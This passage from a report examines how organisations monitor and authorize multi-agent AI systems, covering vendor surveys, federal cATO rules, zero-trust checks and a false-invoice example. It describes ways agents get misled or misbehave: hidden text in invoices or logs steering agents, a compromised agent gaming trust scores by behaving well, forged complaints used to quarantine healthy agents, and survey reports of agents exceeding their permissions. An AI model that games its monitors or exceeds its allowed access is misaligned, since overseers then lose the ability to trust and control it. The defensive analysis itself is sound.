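The incident is well documented because two companies and an outside team published accounts based on partly separate records. The business cascades described earlier, such as Snyk's planning agent with the wrong units and the six agencies' procurement failure, are hypothetical. A vendor's story about an unnamed customer is hardly better evidence, since nobody can check the dates, the number of agents or how the error spread. Such stories can suggest what to test for, but they don't show how often cascades occur in business.

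Published incidents also probably over-represent dramatic break-ins and organisations with good logs. This one became public because it had an outside victim, and Hugging Face disclosed it before knowing who was responsible. If the agents had never left OpenAI's network, the public might not have heard about the events of May and June. A company whose agents fill its own supplier register with false account numbers has no outside victim and little reason to publish. If it kept poor records, it may not know that anything spread.

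### What companies say about their monitoring

Surveys reach companies that never publicly disclose an incident, but they depend on what respondents know and choose to admit. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that promotes good security practice, ran three of the most relevant surveys. For each, a company that sells agent security or identity products paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, commissioned a fourth.

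| Sponsor | Respondents | Survey date | Had an agent-related incident in the past year | Finding on monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strata | 285 IT and security professionals | September–October 2025 | Not in the published summary | 21% keep a real-time register of their agents |
| Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | September and November 2025 | 47% | 16% are highly confident that they can detect threats specific to agents |
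| Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | January 2026 | 65% | 82% discovered agents they hadn't known about |
| Gravitee | 750 technology executives | Published in 2026 | 88%, including suspected incidents | 47% of agents are not actively monitored and secured |

According to Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), 32% of respondents to the Strata survey kept a register that wasn't updated in real time, 32% planned to build one within a year, 8% had none and 9% were unsure. Only 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system in all their environments, while 46% could do so in some. Of the organisations surveyed, 45% had end-to-end session tracing, 43% had "context-aware audit logging" and 19% had none of these controls, while 17% of respondents didn't know.

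Although 45% say they have end-to-end tracing, only 28% can trace actions everywhere, probably because many organisations trace sessions on one platform and lose track of them when they move to another. A company could truthfully report end-to-end tracing and still be unable to follow a false account number from one department to another.

The percentages also mix different kinds of organisations. Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the page that presents the full report, reports that only 40% have agents in production and another 31% are running pilots or tests. An organisation still planning its first agent has little need for a real-time register. Among organisations with working agents, the share that keeps one may therefore be higher than 21%, but the published summary doesn't separate the groups.

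The Token Security survey is the best evidence that respondents overestimate how well they can see their AI agents. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reports that 68% were highly confident in their visibility of agents, but 82% had discovered unknown agents in the past year, and 41% had done so several times. At least half of the respondents must therefore have been highly confident and also have discovered unknown agents. The press release's less careful headline is that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but respondents reported agents they had already found. A company that searches thoroughly will discover more unknown agents, so part of the 82% may reflect good monitoring.

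The release also reports that incidents exposed data at 61% of organisations and caused financial losses at 35%. It adds that no respondent reported an incident without material business impact, so these percentages probably refer only to the 65% who had an incident. In that case, about 40% of all respondents had a data exposure.

Zenity's figures, reported in Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), show that 53% of organisations had agents exceed their intended permissions, while 8% said this never happened. Zenity's chief executive concludes that such violations are "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". Nine in ten matches these figures only if it includes everyone who didn't answer "never", and it doesn't measure how often the violations occur.

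The same survey found that organisations needed hours or days to detect and respond to incidents. This excludes incidents that nobody detected, so the true average is probably longer. The agents at Hugging Face went from running their first command on one server to controlling several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

Gravitee's figures need the most caution. According to a copy of an article on longform.social, the 88% comes from a question about whether the organisation had "experienced or suspected" an incident, so it may include suspicions that turned out to be nothing. The article also says that Gravitee's claim that large firms in the US and UK run 3 million agents comes from multiplying the survey's average of 36.9 agents per firm by the two countries' roughly 85,250 firms of the relevant size, which gives 3.1 million. A few respondents with thousands of agents could raise that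 average a great deal.

The article reports that 53% of agents lack active monitoring and security, while Gravitee's press release gives 47%. The two figures add up to 100%, so someone may have confused the monitored agents with the unmonitored ones. The sample is also uncertain, because Claw Times attributes the same 88% to a Gravitee survey of 919 executives and practitioners. The release also describes all the unmonitored agents, an estimated 1.5 million, as "at risk of going rogue", but a lack of monitoring is not evidence of how an agent behaves. None of these numbers is safe to use in a risk assessment.

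The incident rates of 47%, 65% and 88% can't all describe the same population. Growth in the use of agents may explain part of the gap between the two CSA surveys, but they were only about two months apart, so differences in what counted as an incident and in who chose to answer are a more likely cause. People who have just had trouble with agents are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about agent security. An organisation without logs will report few incidents, so a high rate can be a sign of better monitoring.

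The surveys agree more closely on attribution. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) covers another CSA survey, sponsored by the identity vendor Aembit. In Aembit's summary, 68% of organisations couldn't clearly distinguish the actions of agents from those of people. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) reports that fewer than half of more than 300 security executives could confidently say where their agents were, what they could access or what they were allowed to do. Okta also sells identity products, so this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent surveys would be. But respondents have little to gain from admitting this weakness, and Salesforce's SOC described the same gap in its own early logs. It's reasonable to believe that many organisations have this problem, even if the percentages are unreliable.

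A more useful survey would ask each respondent to pick a payment that an agent made last month, find out who authorised it, and report how long that took.

### 1.8 million prompts and 30 alerts

Evidence on how many alerts agents cause in practice is thinner still. The most quoted figure is that Salesforce reduces 1.8 million prompts a day on its agent platform to fewer than 30 alerts. It comes from a talk by Matt Rittinghouse and Millie Huang, two of the company's data scientists, at the [un]prompted 2026 security conference. Handelman (2026), in *[un]prompted 2026* lists the talk with both numbers in its title, so the numbers come from the speakers. The rest of the claim, including that the numbers are daily and that the alerts are "actionable", comes from other people's summaries. Two of these are titled *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*. One calculates a ratio of 60,000 prompts to 1 alert, and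 the other adds that the system looks at what agents do and never reads customers' prompts.

The ratio shows that a SOC can reduce alerts to a number people can handle. At five minutes each, 30 alerts take two and a half hours. But a detector that raised 30 alerts at random would have the same ratio, and the summaries don't include how many of the 30 were real problems or how many problems the system missed.

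Codenotary, another vendor, says its product monitors more than 3 million interactions a day and flags about 7% of them as potentially unsafe or non-compliant (Salivio, 2026, *Codenotary flags 210,000 risky AI agent actions daily*). That rate is about 4,200 times Salesforce's. Checking each flag for five minutes would take 17,500 hours a day, so people can't be reviewing them one by one. The two companies are almost certainly counting different things, since Codenotary's total includes operational anomalies and compliance breaches, while Salesforce's is what remains after filtering.

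Salesforce also has a reason to publish a small number, which suggests that the monitoring on its platform is precise, while Codenotary sells monitoring and has a reason to publish a large one, which suggests that customers need it. Neither figure can replace the false-alarm and detection rates needed for the base-rate calculation. A SOC choosing a product could ask the vendor for three numbers from a live deployment: how many alerts analysts opened, the share they confirmed, and the share of deliberately planted problems the product found.

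## How monitoring evidence feeds authorization

An alert has an effect only when a person or a program uses it to decide what an agent may do next. Officials and vendors use the word "continuous" for two very different decisions of this kind. A senior person usually decides, from weeks or months of evidence, whether a whole system, such as the company's team of invoice agents, may keep running. Software has to decide in a fraction of a second whether a single request, such as "Pay invoice 4471", may go ahead.

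An organisation can review its agents' permissions regularly and still fail to check their individual actions, or the reverse. An official could renew the invoice system's permission every month while nothing compared the bank account on invoice 4471 with the supplier's usual one. Strict checks on every payment would not reveal that a third of the company's agents were missing from its inventory.

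### Permission to keep operating

US federal agencies need an authorization to operate (ATO) for each information system. Under NIST's Risk Management Framework (RMF), an authorizing official reviews evidence of the system's security and accepts the remaining risk. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026) explains that an ATO covers the people, processes and technology that serve a particular mission, so the same software normally needs another ATO when different people use it for a different mission.

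A traditional authorization to operate (ATO) assesses a system at one point in time, and getting one is slow. ATARC's *Continuous Authorization to Operate (cATO) Implementation Playbook* puts the wait at 6 to 36 months and notes that teams often freeze updates while they wait so the paperwork still matches the system. GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times* reports an official's estimate of up to two years. These figures are rough. Carroll searched public and internal government sources for baseline data on ATO timelines, found none, and so couldn't measure precisely how much any reform has helped.

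Ongoing authorization replaces a point-in-time assessment with regular monitoring. ATARC quotes the definition in NIST SP 800-37, which describes monitoring controls and risks "to determine if risks remain acceptable over time". The authorization to operate (ATO) then needs no end date as long as monitoring keeps supplying evidence. "Continuous" monitoring means checking often enough to support the authorization decision, so an automated check might run every second and a manual one once a year.

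The US defence department's version of ongoing authorization is the continuous authorization to operate (cATO). ATARC treats the two terms as synonyms, but the department reserves cATO for software from approved development platforms and sets extra conditions. Rise8, a consultancy that works on these authorizations, complains in its *cATO Manifesto* that there is little consensus on what a cATO is. Anyone who claims to have one should therefore be able to name the criteria it met.

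FedRAMP, the federal programme that certifies cloud services, leaves most of the monitoring to the agencies that use them. FedRAMP's *Ongoing Agency Authorization* requires an agency to review the provider's reports and also monitor its own settings, accounts and logs. An agency that doesn't do this must accept the risk. If an agency ran invoice agents on a certified platform, it would know that the platform met FedRAMP's requirements, but would still have to check for itself whom its agents were paying. It might also struggle to get more detailed traces, because FedRAMP discourages agencies from requesting extra information from a provider without a demonstrable need.

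### Which US rules apply now

On 24 September 2025, the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct (CSRMC) (Department of War, 2025). It called the RMF the "previous" framework and criticised its static checklists. The new construct has five phases, from design to operations, and ten principles, including automation and continuous monitoring. Automated monitoring starts when a system goes into service. The announcement contains no thresholds or list of required evidence.

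The older rules are still around. CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (November 2025) lists the department's RMF instruction, and Carroll still called the RMF the governing framework in August 2026. The online library of the DoD chief information officer (CIO) still included the cATO memo, evaluation criteria and implementation guide in July 2026. A team that wants a cATO should probably prepare to meet those criteria and ask its authorizing official how the CSRMC changes them.

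A newer instruction, the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), took effect on 8 September. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, AI services that help write the department's proprietary software need formal cybersecurity approval, and providers must let designated authorities audit and monitor use of the services. Executive Gov reports that the automated pipelines that build and deliver software also need authorization and monitoring. These rules concern AI in software development, so they would be of little help to an official deciding whether a team of agents may pay invoices.

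Per-request authorization decisions across the department depend on a shared system for identifying people and programs, and that system is at an early stage. *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in November DISA, the department's IT agency, was still looking for a company to build a prototype.

### What a cATO demands

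DoD CIO's *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022), the founding memo, requires a system's owners to monitor its security controls continuously, respond to attacks in real time or near real time, and build software on an approved platform with security checks at every stage. Scanning for weaknesses and patching them doesn't count as responding to attacks.

DoD CIO's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* lists the evidence an applicant needs. The applicant must have a current ATO with no serious findings. Its monitoring must have automated triggers and approved thresholds for internal and external threats, and a dashboard must show the results in near real time. The applicant must also show that its control gates, the checkpoints that can stop software from going any further, all work, and explain what closes and reopens each one. A qualified outside party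 must run a test attack on the system within 90 days and then once a year. Staff must rehearse their response to alerts.

The *DevSecOps Continuous Authorization Implementation Guide* (Smiley, 2024) covers how to put this into practice. Executive Gov reports that the guide lists the same three abilities. Anchore (2024), a software-security vendor, reports that it adds specific security and development metrics.

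A cATO has no expiry date, but the department can revoke it after poor monitoring results, a change in how much risk it will accept, or an incident caused by bad security practice. When an anomaly exceeds the agreed thresholds, the team that defends the system can start a review, and the chief information security officer decides whether to revoke the cATO. After a revocation, the system can return to its original ATO if the previous authorizing official agrees. Losing a cATO would therefore slow the approval of updates to invoice agents, but it wouldn't by itself stop payments.

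Incident triage can also be too slow to stop an error from spreading. Edwards (2026), in *DOW CIO Issues Memo on Cybersecurity Service Provider Certification Requirements*, reports that the department's defence teams have up to 72 hours to triage an incident. That is about 4,000 times as long as the 65 seconds the false account number took to get from the retrieval step to the payment instruction.

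No agency appears to have published a cATO for a multi-agent system, though an agency may have granted one without announcing it. The Army cATOs that FedTech (2025) describes cover conventional software, such as the battlefield command software for its Nett Warrior programme. The nearest case is an ordinary ATO for a single product, GARY, which WashingtonExec's *CORAS AI Agent GARY Secures IL5 ATO* (2025) calls one of the first generative AI agents cleared for defence environments. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, which uses AI agents to prepare options for commanders. *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) reports promises of rigorous testing and oversight but doesn't mention a cATO.

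### An evidence table for agents

There is no official precedent, so a team has to work out which agent records would satisfy such criteria. The table is one proposal. The three thresholds marked ATARC come from its playbook, and the rest are invented starting points. A private company has no authorizing official, but its finance director could do the same job for the invoice agents.

| Control | Evidence | Freshness | Threshold for action | Who decides |
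|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent inventory | Registered agents, compared with agents seen in traces, gateway logs and token requests | Hourly | Any unregistered agent | The gateway blocks it, and the system owner registers or removes it |
| Delegation | Share of calls with a complete delegation chain, by type of action | Every payment, and daily for the rest | Below 100% for payments or 98% for lookups | The policy decision point refuses the payment, and the system owner fixes the rest |
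| Revocation | Time from the order until the last affected agent's calls fail, in a drill | Monthly, and after changes to the identity system | Over 10 seconds for payments | Head of security |
| Detector coverage | Share of planted false invoices caught before payment | Monthly, and after every model change | Fewer than 19 out of 20 | Authorizing official |
| Log completeness | 100 calls from the gateway log, looked up in the agents' traces | Monthly | Fewer than 98 found | Head of security |
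| Detection time | Average time from the start of an incident to its detection | After each incident | Over 72 hours (ATARC) | SOC manager |
| Response time | Time from detection to the first action | After each incident | Over 1 hour for high-risk systems (ATARC) | SOC manager |
| Alert quality | Share of alerts that turn out to be false | Weekly | Over 10% for high-risk systems (ATARC) | SOC manager |

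The share of calls with a complete delegation chain is misleading as a single number. If agents make a million calls a day and 1,000 of them are payments, every payment could lack a complete chain and the overall share could still be 99.9%. The table therefore separates payments from lookups.

Small tests also give only a rough estimate of a detector's coverage. A detector that catches all 20 planted invoices could still miss up to 14% of real ones, assuming the planted ones are typical. The average detection time, like the survey figures on detection, leaves out incidents that nobody noticed.

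ATARC's limit, which keeps false alerts below 10% of all alerts, is not realistic for agent calls. In the earlier example with ten bad calls in a million, the SOC gets 9.5 true alerts a day, so it could have only about one false alert a day, or one per million good calls. A team under pressure to meet that limit would be tempted to switch detectors off. A better policy would apply the limit to alerts that automatically block something and set a looser one for alerts that only open a case.

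When a threshold is crossed, an organization can restrict what the agents may do instead of shutting the system down. If the detectors caught only 12 of the 20 planted invoices, the finance director could let the agents keep preparing payments but have a person release each one. The director could restore the agents' power to pay if the detectors did better on a later test, or withdraw it altogether if they failed again.

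Using monitoring evidence in authorization works best if someone has written down what the agents may do. The FedScoop commentary *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys* proposes an authority statement for every agentic system, listing its credentials, network reach, data access and the actions it can take without human approval. The commentary sorts agents into three levels: those that only advise, those that take reversible actions, and those whose actions have serious consequences. A payment agent belongs in the highest level, which calls for independent testing, strong isolation and rapid revocation. The authority statement can set the outer limits for the software that decides on each request.

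### A fresh decision on every request

Zero trust is a security approach in which a request gets no special rights for coming from inside the network. A service called the policy decision point decides whether each request may proceed, and a gateway enforces the decision.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that sorts customer-support tickets. It gets broad access at start-up and keeps relying on that initial authorization. An attacker compromises a scheduling component, uses the stale permission to reach account-management functions, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies therefore recommend that a central policy decision point make a fresh decision for each request.

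The full loop has six steps.

1. **Event.** An agent makes a request, and the gateway holds it.
2. **Risk signal.** The gateway collects what the decision depends on, such as both agents' identities, the delegation chain, the amount, and any recent alerts.
3. **Decision.** The policy decision point allows the request, refuses it, or holds it for a person.
4. **Narrower scope or revocation.** If the problem lies with the agent, the policy decision point also reduces or removes what the agent may do next.
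5. **Propagation.** Every permission that another agent derived from the reduced one has to shrink with it.
6. **Review.** A person decides whether to restore the permission, and the result goes into the evidence table.

Nextgov's commentators want permissions to narrow at each step of a delegation chain and revocations to reach every agent in seconds, but revocations can easily take longer. If each agent checks for revocations every 30 seconds and only then informs the next one, the last agent in a chain of four might not receive a revocation for two minutes, which is longer than the invoice task took. If every agent's requests go through the same policy decision point, a revocation takes effect at each agent's next request.

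Revocation can also fail when tokens are long-lived. The orchestrator received its token for ordering payments at 09:02:41. If that token was valid for an hour and the payment agent checked only its signature and expiry time, the agent would have kept accepting it until 10:02:41, even if the identity provider had cancelled it.

*The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, by Kovalsky of the security vendor Netskope, describes agents that authenticate once and then use the same credentials for a whole session. A SOC needs to know whether its own agents do this, because such a session may never trigger a new check. The article gives a real example of the danger. In August 2025, attackers stole tokens belonging to Drift, an AI sales chat agent, and used them to take data from more than 700 organisations. The tokens carried Drift's own broad access, so a check that asked only whether a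 token was valid would probably have let the attackers through.

### The last moment to stop the payment

The table applies the loop to the invoice case. It assumes the policy decision point can look up, in a record the agents can't change, which accounts the company has paid before. The time of the bank request is invented but falls within the three seconds the payment call lasted.

| Time | Request | Signal | Decision |
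|---|---|---|---|
| 09:13:02 | Orchestrator asks the retrieval agent to extract the invoice | None | Allow |
| 09:13:31 | Orchestrator sends the details to the check agent | Account ends in 7731, but the last payment went to 2209 | Allow, and mark the task as risky |
| 09:13:33 | Check agent queries the supplier register | Task is risky | Allow reading, refuse changes |
| 09:14:07 | Orchestrator tells the payment agent to pay | New account, and no sign that anyone has confirmed it | Hold for a person |
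| 09:14:09 | Payment agent sends the payment to the bank | The same | **Hold. This is the last moment at which the company can stop the payment itself** |

Only 38 seconds pass between the first request that contains the false number and the request to the bank. An analyst could hardly open and understand an alert in that time, so the hold has to be automatic. After 09:14:09 the company depends on the bank to stop or return the money. The company could gain time by scheduling every payment to a new account for the next day.

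Once the payment is on hold, a clerk calls the supplier on a number from an old contract, because the one on the invoice could also be false. The supplier confirms that its account still ends in 2209. The policy decision point then keeps the orchestrator's limit of EUR 25,000 per payment but restricts its authority to accounts the company has paid before. The payment agent acts on the orchestrator's authority, so the same restriction applies to its next request. The SOC also holds every other task that contains 7731. After investigators have found the cause, the finance manager decides when to restore the wider authority.

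The result depends almost entirely on the payment record. If the policy decision point had only the agents' identities and permissions, it would return "allow", as it did in the original log. It would also allow the payment if it used the supplier register after the check agent had written 7731 there. Limiting each permission to one task, as FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* recommends, wouldn't help either, because the permission for this task would contain the false account number.

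### Limits, breakers, quarantine and approval

Monitoring can also trigger measures that contain a problem before anyone understands it.

A rate limit caps how much an agent can do in a given time. If the payment agent could make only one unapproved payment an hour to new accounts, a fraudster who changed every invoice would get one payment an hour instead of all of them. The limit wouldn't stop the first false payment, so it suits actions where the harm from one bad action is bearable.

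A circuit breaker stops calls to a system after repeated failures. It waits for a set time, lets a test call through, and resumes normal traffic if that call succeeds. In the earlier example of retries that multiply into 27 calls, a breaker that opened after five failures would let only five through. But a breaker responds only to errors and delays, so a false account number, which causes neither, would not trigger it.

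Quarantine cuts an agent off from other agents and tools without deleting it. The cATO criteria from the DoD CIO include automation that shuts down bad containers, the packages in which much modern software runs. Isolating an agent is usually a better first step, because shutting it down may destroy the memory that investigators need. The SOC also has to hold the agent's queued messages, or other agents will keep acting on them.

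Human approval is the slowest measure, but it takes little staff time for invoices. If one invoice in 100 contains a new account, a company with 1,000 invoices a day has ten payments to confirm, which takes 50 minutes at five minutes each. Approval would have stopped the false payment. The six agencies advise that system designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. They suggest approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by a person as well for those with high stakes. Agreement between agents that run on the same model shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

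The agencies recommend these measures without testing their effect. The closest evidence is the test by Xie and colleagues, in which a defence that could block messages worked far better than one that could only observe them. That supports giving monitors some power to intervene, but it doesn't show how well rate limits or circuit breakers work. A company could find out by repeating its planted-invoice test with each measure on and then off, and counting the false payments that get through.

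### When a safeguard causes the outage

A false alarm that stops one agent can stop all the work that depends on that agent. Suppose an invoice task passes through six agents, and a monitor on each wrongly halts 1% of tasks. If these errors are independent, about 5.9% of tasks stop somewhere, or 59 of the day's 1,000 invoices. A false alarm that quarantined the check agent would hold up every invoice, about 125 an hour in an eight-hour day. If the orchestrator treated each refusal as a failure and made a new plan, the safeguard itself would start a cascade.

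This is a good reason to block narrowly, so that a held payment can wait for a person while lookups and other invoices continue. The gateway should also report the request as held, not failed, so that the orchestrator doesn't retry it. A2A's AUTH_REQUIRED state could be used to report this. Every automatic block needs a named person who can lift it at any hour.

The policy decision point can fail too, and then every request has to wait. During an outage, the company could refuse payments but let lookups use decisions from the last few minutes. Most work could then continue, with a small risk that some permissions are out of date. Some legitimate payments will still be held by mistake, but a late payment is usually easier to fix than one sent to a stranger.

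### Trust scores that an agent can earn

The six agencies also recommend trust scores, which summarise an agent's past behaviour and fall when it does something unusual. An attacker can exploit such a score by behaving well for a long time. For example, a compromised retrieval agent could process small invoices correctly all day and alter a large one. Suppose each new score is 99% of the old one, plus 0.01 if the latest call raised no alert. If an agent with a perfect score of 1 is caught in one fraud, its score drops to 0.99, and 69 clean calls restore half of the loss.

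An attacker could also lower another agent's score. If complaints from other agents counted as alerts, 36 false complaints in a row would push a perfect score below 0.7. If agents were quarantined below 0.7, the attacker could use this to shut down a healthy agent.

A trust score is safer if it can reduce an agent's authority but never raise it above a fixed limit. A payment agent, for example, should need approval for a new account however good its record is. The score should give more weight to actions that could do more harm and rely on records the agent can't write. A complaint from another agent should lead to a review, and to quarantine only if independent evidence supports it. When the agent's model or instructions change, the old score is no longer good evidence and should be reset.

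People who widen an agent's authority by hand face a similar problem. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that the command gives its agents more autonomy as they demonstrate their abilities, while keeping a person involved in all work. This is sensible, but good results on routine, supervised tasks are weak evidence of how an agent would handle a rare case unsupervised. The command would learn more by planting rare cases in the agents' work.

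### Agents that nobody assessed

An authorizing official approves a system at a particular time, but users and orchestrators keep creating agents afterward. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil, the US defence department's AI platform, had more than 100,000 custom agents by July 2026. Reviewing each for one hour would take 50 people about a year, and many agents would have changed by then.

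An official can instead approve a type of agent. The approval would state which tools and data such agents may use, which other agents they may call, and how long they may exist. A new agent that stays within these limits needs only an automatic entry in the registry, and the gateway blocks anything unregistered. A sub-agent gets part of its parent's authority and loses it when the task ends. Similarly, the cATO process already lets an approved platform release new software without a new authorization each time.

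The weakness of this approach is that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together. One approved agent may read documents from outside and another may change supplier records. If the first can send messages to the second, hidden text in an invoice can affect the supplier records. The official therefore has to approve the connections between agents as well as the agents themselves, and the SOC has to compare the approved connections with the calls it observes. Kovalsky calls the gradual growth of an agent's access "authority drift" and argues that nobody evaluates the agent's total access. A simple first step would be a monthly comparison of each agent's current access with its original approval.

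### Dashboards that stay green

Monitoring evidence can also become a goal in itself. On the day of the false payment, most of the evidence table would have looked excellent, because every agent was in the registry, the delegation chain was complete, and the logs contained every call. These rows measure whether the company could investigate a bad payment, and improving them does not necessarily prevent one.

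Some evidence suggests that this happens with cATOs. Rise8's *History* claims that many organisations got the benefits of continuous deployment without doing the security work, and that insiders saw the 2022 memo as an attempt to clean up. Rise8 sells help with doing cATOs properly, so it has an interest in the claim. But Carroll also criticises federal authorization for producing "compliance theater" instead of real security.

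The cATO criteria partly address the objection because they include measures of effectiveness and business impact, working demonstrations of control gates, and attacks by outside testers. For agents, the equivalents are planted invoices and revocation drills. Someone outside the team should choose the planted cases and change them regularly, or the team will tune its detectors to pass the test. If the detectors miss the planted invoices, the agents should no longer be allowed to pay invoices unsupervised, even if every other check passes.

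GovCIO Media reports that the department is testing AI agents that would automate parts of the ATO process. Text planted in the logs could mislead these agents, just as it can mislead a SOC's AI tools, so the authorizing official should get the results of the planted tests directly from the people who ran them.
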